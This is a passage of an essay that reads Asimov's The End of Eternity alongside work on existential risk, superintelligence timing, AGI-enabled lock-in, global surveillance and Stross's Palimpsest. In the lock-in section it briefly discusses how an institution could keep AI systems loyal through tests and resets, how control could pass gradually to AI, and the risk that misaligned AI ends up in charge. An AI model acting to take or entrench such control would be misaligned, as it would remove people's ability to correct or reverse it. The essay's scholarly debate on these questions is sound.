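Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all possible future generations count, even a very long delay can be justified when it lowers existential risk. For example, if a civilisation spread across the galaxy would last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

On those figures even Eternity might have a defence. About fifteen million years pass between its founding and the end of the Hidden Centuries, which is 1.5% of a billion. If the Eternals had cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points and then let people go to the stars, the delay would have been worthwhile. So Noÿs can't condemn them for the length of the delay alone. Her argument also needs the rival species, or some other reason why people who set out late never arrive.

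In his 2026 paper, Bostrom mentions this earlier result and then asks when people should build superintelligent AI if only those now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could develop medicine that cures ageing. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without such medicine and about 1,400 with it, because their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected lifespan should then accept an immediate launch with up to a 97% chance of killing everybody. If the medicine added just 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

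Those figures assume a choice between now and never. When Bostrom assumes instead that safety research reduces the danger over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile. The wait is typically a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to test. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

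In the novel, the Eternals are cautious because they look after the comfort of people in each century, while Noÿs takes risks because she thinks of the whole future of the species. In Bostrom's work, concern for the whole future instead favours patience and concern for people alive today favours haste, so caring about the long term doesn't by itself lead someone to agree with Noÿs.

When the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was posted on LessWrong, one commenter expected people to quote it as a general case for acceleration. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that its viewpoint is not the one he would endorse all things considered. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

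### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers show how much depends on the rivals. Suppose that in each century a society can reach the stars, go extinct, or do neither, and that the first two outcomes are final. A bold society has a 5% chance of reaching the stars and a 1% chance of extinction, while a cautious one has a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance. The probability of eventual success is the chance of success per century divided by the chance of any final outcome, which is 5/6 (83%) for the bold society and 1/1.1 (91%) for the cautious one. If there is also a 0.5% chance per century that rivals take the galaxy first, which is also final, the probabilities become 5/6.5 (77%) for the bold society and 1/1.6 (63%) for the cautious one.

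| Society | Reaches the stars, per century | Goes extinct, per century | Eventual success, no rivals | Eventual success, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5% | 1% | 83% | 77% |
| Cautious | 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 62.5% |
| Suppresses spaceflight | 0% | any | 0% | 0% |

Without rivals, the cautious society succeeds more often than the bold one because it cuts its risk to a tenth while cutting its progress only to a fifth. If it cut its risk only to a quarter, it would succeed 80% of the time, less often than the bold society. Rivals hurt the cautious society more because it takes longer to reach a final result, on average about 91 centuries without rivals, compared with about 17 for the bold society. Once the chance of rivals arriving exceeds 0.125% per century, or one in 800, the bold society succeeds more often.

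The parable therefore depends on how much caution slows progress and on whether there is a deadline. Nobody has found a rival species, so a real deadline would have to come from somewhere else. Natural disasters are probably too rare to set one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century, far below the point where the order reverses. RWallace fears that the present window of opportunity may close and never open again. Readers of that post argued over whether a fallen civilisation could rebuild after its ancestors had used up the easily mined ores, and one answered that the wreckage would make better ore than any natural seam.

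Weapons that already exist are a more serious worry. The hazard of 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example comes to nearly 10% a century. If the cautious society gave up most of its progress without reducing that hazard, it would have only about a one in ten chance of reaching the stars, while a bold society facing the same hazard would have about a one in three chance. Caution has to reduce the hazard as well as slow progress, and simply halting progress might not reduce it.

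Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A society that has been too cautious can change its mind until a deadline passes, but it can't recover from extinction. The Eternals have more room for error than any real government because they can change history. They could have let the 2456th century keep its spaceships, watched the next few hundred years, and taken the ships away afterwards if it went badly. Their caution is therefore harder to excuse than that of people who have only one history.

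## The case that the danger is control that cannot be undone

On a second interpretation of the novel, what is wrong with Eternity is that a small, secret body chooses everyone's history, and nobody living in that history can refuse. Too much caution is only one of the mistakes such a body can make. Suppose Eternity had promoted spaceflight, and a Technician had secretly restored the ships whenever a century gave them up. People who fault the Eternals for their caution would have little left to complain about, but the Eternals would still be choosing for everyone. If the people of each century had instead argued about spaceflight in public and voted to stay at home, they might have chosen badly, but a later generation could have voted again.

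Stoddard (2010) puts this reading most directly in *Palimpsest*, a review of a Charles Stross novella for a libertarian newsletter. He compares the novella with Asimov's novel, says both heroes discover that their organisation is the problem and not the solution, and concludes that "the problem is power". Boris Smus, reviewing Asimov's novel on his own website, blames Eternity's failure on a few flawed people making centralised decisions for all of humanity. He adds that a 1987 Soviet film version portrays the Allwhen Council as stooges sitting in the Supreme Soviet. Theory-Practice's *The End of Eternity (again)* likens Harlan to one of Plato's philosopher-kings and notes how often the Eternals repeat that they serve the greatest good for the greatest number. They apply that standard to every century, whatever its inhabitants value.

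Smus mentions a century that wants another century's cure for cancer. The Council can't allow it, because so many surviving patients would change history too much. The people asking think they are dealing with a trading company, so they don't know that anyone has weighed the patients' lives against a plan. A Reality Change also removes the people most likely to object to it. After Harlan moves the container in the 2456th century, nobody there remembers having had spaceships.

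### What a lasting lock-in needs

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it technically feasible for an institution to hold one set of goals in place for millions of years. It doesn't argue that anyone will do this. The paper defines a feature of the future as locked in once the range of ways it could turn out has become much smaller. Lock-in of the values held by everyone with power counts even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts for millions of years, and Eternity meets that test.

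Such an institution must preserve its values, carry out its intentions and prevent disruption. Writing is a poor way to preserve values, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and consult them about new cases. It could keep copies in many places, and the chance that random damage would alter most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

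Eternity has nothing like this. It has its founder's memoir, which the Council keeps secret, and it relies on training boys recruited at fifteen. Recruits from thousands of societies ought to want different things for it, yet Smus finds Twissell, whom he places in the 30,000th century, nearly identical to Harlan from the 95th. Eternity's own Changes have made the centuries alike, so its recruits arrive with much the same outlook.

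Eternity's greatest weakness is that it has to rely on people to carry out its intentions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human staff always have other desires, such as survival, status and sex. Finge's jealousy and Harlan's love affair are examples. An institution staffed by AI could test each system in simulated crises, often reset it to a trusted version, and have several copies vote on hard decisions. If the institution still feared that new ideas would change its values, it could stop philosophical research or halt technological progress altogether.

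Stagnation can be a tool of control as well as a result of timidity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

They suggest that a dominant institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space in order to prevent disruption. Eternity does all three. It steers centuries away from nuclear research, keeps time travel to itself and removes spaceships. The Eternals say space travel wastes resources, and they probably believe it, but the policy also keeps everyone within their reach.

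### What brings Eternity down

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons governments have not lasted. Foreigners intervene, as when the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. New technologies favour new values. People inside the state rebel, sometimes with the help of the soldiers or officials it depends on.

Outside intervention and internal rebellion together bring Eternity down. Noÿs comes from centuries the Eternals can't enter and has a kind of time travel they lack, while Harlan is a trusted Technician with access to the controls. On his own, Harlan only damages Eternity, and he agrees to repair the damage. He abandons Eternity for good only after Noÿs tells him what it does to humanity. The ageing of its members matters much less, since Eternity has long replaced those who die without changing its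 policy.

This makes the novel more hopeful than the theory. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, no one like Harlan could refuse to do his part, and a single world institution would leave no human outsiders to intervene. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the main remaining threat would be an alien civilisation, which might already be stronger when the two first met. Their theory depends on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They are less sure of this step than of the others, and think misaligned AI may end up in charge if people never solve it.

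On this view, not all stability is bad. People might want to entrench basic rights, or an institution that only a democratic vote or further moral reflection could change. The people living in the centuries Eternity controls can't change it in either of these ways.

### When survival costs too much

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to worry about lock-in even when it makes people safer. The paper argues against Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later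 time.

The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x marks the action and b marks the baseline, here no world government. If the baseline future is worth 100, the government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 through greater safety and loses 1 × 5 = 5 through worse rule. It is still the recommended choice under Bostrom's rule, even though it leaves people 4 points worse off.

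The result depends on the invented numbers. If the government removed a 6% risk of extinction, it would be worth having despite the same loss. But the Eternals never count that loss. Harlan counts the lives that a Change lengthens and shortens, and leaves out what people lose when somebody else chooses their history.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends influencing the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. It suggests spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies, and writing treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. It also proposes an explicit temporary ban on claiming or settling space, so that whoever gets there first doesn't fix the rules for everyone else. The ban would alarm someone who took the novel as a warning against caution. If the novel is instead a warning against control that cannot be undone, the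 ban is quite different from what Eternity does, because people would know about it and could end it.

### Does safety policy lead to a world like Eternity's?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and argues that a ban on physics would have failed to contain the knowledge and cities would have burned. He writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," whereas Asimov's Eternals un-invent things routinely.

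He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably settle the worst disputes between states, and some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

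A general defence would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such a system would be worth having. He also concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad ideology took hold there, people might never be able to try an alternative.

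Bostrom argues for suppressing only what nearly everybody condemns, which would hardly include spaceships, but the same cameras could be used to suppress those too. He says the system might have to exist before anyone identifies the danger, perhaps on standby, and he quotes a warning that such surveillance would be hard to dismantle. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and stresses the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

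Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, treats Bostrom's paper as a warning of something worse than the dangers it describes. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discusses two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, about an Antichrist who comes to rule the world. Neither writer convincingly explains how he takes power. Thiel says the Antichrist would do it by talking about Armageddon all the time and offering people "peace and safety". Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI, Thiel says, would mean monitoring every keystroke everywhere, and nothing outside a world state could check its power.

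*Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* (Lonsdale) quotes a later *New York Times* interview in which Thiel calls one-world governance people's "default political solution" to existential risks. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) says he also blames growing aversion to risk for decades of stagnation. He therefore holds both of the views that readers take from Asimov's novel, though he draws on other fiction. In the Hoover interview he connects them, arguing that a society without growth would turn nasty and drift towards totalitarian rule.

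Thiel accepts that the technologies are dangerous. He says he would worry more about the world state because nobody else does, but that is a reason to give it more attention, not evidence that it is the more likely disaster. Bostrom's account of the Cold War also counts against him, because both superpowers feared annihilation for decades and this led only to limited disarmament. Eternity doesn't fit Thiel's story either, since the Eternals gained power without frightening anybody.

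The best-known reply to Thiel came before the Hoover interview. Haydn Belfield, who researched existential risk at Cambridge, wrote *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (Belfield, 2023) for Vox in response to a speech in which Thiel told the Oxford Union that scientists had become too frightened of their own work. Belfield wrote that the technologists he met were not usually too fearful. He also rejected the idea that his field only wants to slow technology down. It favours speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones, along with safety tests, stricter laboratory rules and treaties.

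This is a good answer to the charge of causing stagnation. It doesn't settle whether such measures would be enough if Bostrom's hypothesis were true, or what would happen if they weren't. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, also favours regulation and criticises Thiel, but it shares some of his suspicion. It objects that talk of AI "safety" supports the idea that a few people must control the technology.

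In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković looks for measures that need no surveillance state. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so harsh protection could add to the danger. His example is Ye Wenjie, the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional character is weak evidence, but Harlan would also fit the argument, since he ends Eternity after it trains and mistreats him.

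None of these writers appears to cite *The End of Eternity*. Their arguments resemble the novel's, but there is no sign that it influenced them.

### Can a restraint stay temporary?

Almost none of this reading's objections to Eternity would apply to a temporary, public restraint that the people living under it could lift. Critics doubt that such a restraint would stay temporary, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest how it might last. Rulers could begin with enough control to last a few decades and add more over time, so there might be no single moment when anyone decided to make it permanent. Once they had set up central enforcement, extending it could take few extra resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who secures ten years in power, uses them to secure twenty more, and has AGI before those run out.

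Belfield complains that Donald Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and nuclear arms treaties, which suggests that some restraints are too easy to escape. Those agreements left governments independent, with their own armies and the power to withdraw. An expiry clause offers much less protection if only the body it restrains can enforce it.

People could also give up control gradually, by handing one task after another to AI. Each handover could be as small and sensible as a Minimum Necessary Change. A passenger can stop using a self-driving car, but a country that had given AI thousands of tasks might no longer have anyone who could do them. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a transfer of control to AI as a key moment of lock-in whether people make it willingly or not.

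### Noÿs as a guardian

Noÿs behaves very much like an Eternal, which is a problem for the second reading. She works in secret, on behalf of people nobody chose, using knowledge of the future that nobody else can check. Smus notes that she has been manipulating events throughout, playing Finge, Harlan and Twissell off against one another. The choice she gives Harlan would replace every person in millions of years of history, far more than any single Reality Change does, and none of them has a say. Nobody could undo it either, whereas the Eternals can at least reverse a Change they regret.

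Noÿs's best defence is that she leaves nobody in control. The Eternals can reverse their individual decisions, but humanity can't undo their control, because only they can decide to end it. Noÿs makes one irreversible decision and then gives up the means of making another. The kettle is gone, and people after 1932 can make and correct their own mistakes. By the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, she undoes a lock-in, because many more futures are possible once Eternity is gone.

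That defence justifies ending Eternity better than it justifies the letter to Italy. Harlan's choice removes the Eternals before Noÿs posts the letter, so sending it is a further attempt to steer people. She could have left them to discover nuclear fission for themselves. Asimov's later novels also put hidden guardians in the new history, so removing one controller didn't keep others away.

### *Palimpsest*, Stross's rewrite

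Charles Stross has said his novella *Palimpsest* (2009) is effectively a rewrite of *The End of Eternity*, though he didn't reread Asimov's book before writing it. The novella's version of Eternity is the Stasis, whose agents travel through time to keep humanity alive. As Kara.Reviews' *Review of Palimpsest* explains, humanity always goes extinct, and the Stasis reseeds the Earth each time. A recruit named Pierce begins his training by killing his own grandfather. Later he marries and has children in a far-future civilisation, then finds that someone has rewritten that period so many times that he may never see his family again.

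The Stasis suppresses star travel, as Eternity does, but Stross changes the result. According to a Strange Horizons review of his collection *Wireless*, the Stasis re-engineers the solar system so that life on Earth can last vastly longer than it naturally would. Stoddard puts the last scenes roughly a trillion years from now. Asimov's Eternals fail by their own standard, because their caution ends in extinction. The Stasis largely succeeds, so a reader who objects to it has to object to its power or to the narrow life it allows. Stoddard also notices that the Stasis discourages world governments because they are corrupt and prone to catastrophic failure, but that it doesn't apply this lesson to itself.

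Stross is harder on the rebels than Asimov is. When Pierce meets the person behind the plot against the Stasis, he says he feels as manipulated as he did when he worked for the Stasis's internal affairs department. Harlan, by contrast, stays with Noÿs after finding out that she has used him. Stross also offers no single decisive act that ends time travel. Speculiction's *Review of Palimpsest by Charles Stross* (2014) contrasts his open ending with Asimov's closed one. Kara.Reviews points out that because history in Stross's world is always open to revision, a plot that fails can succeed the next time, and so can the people trying to stop it.
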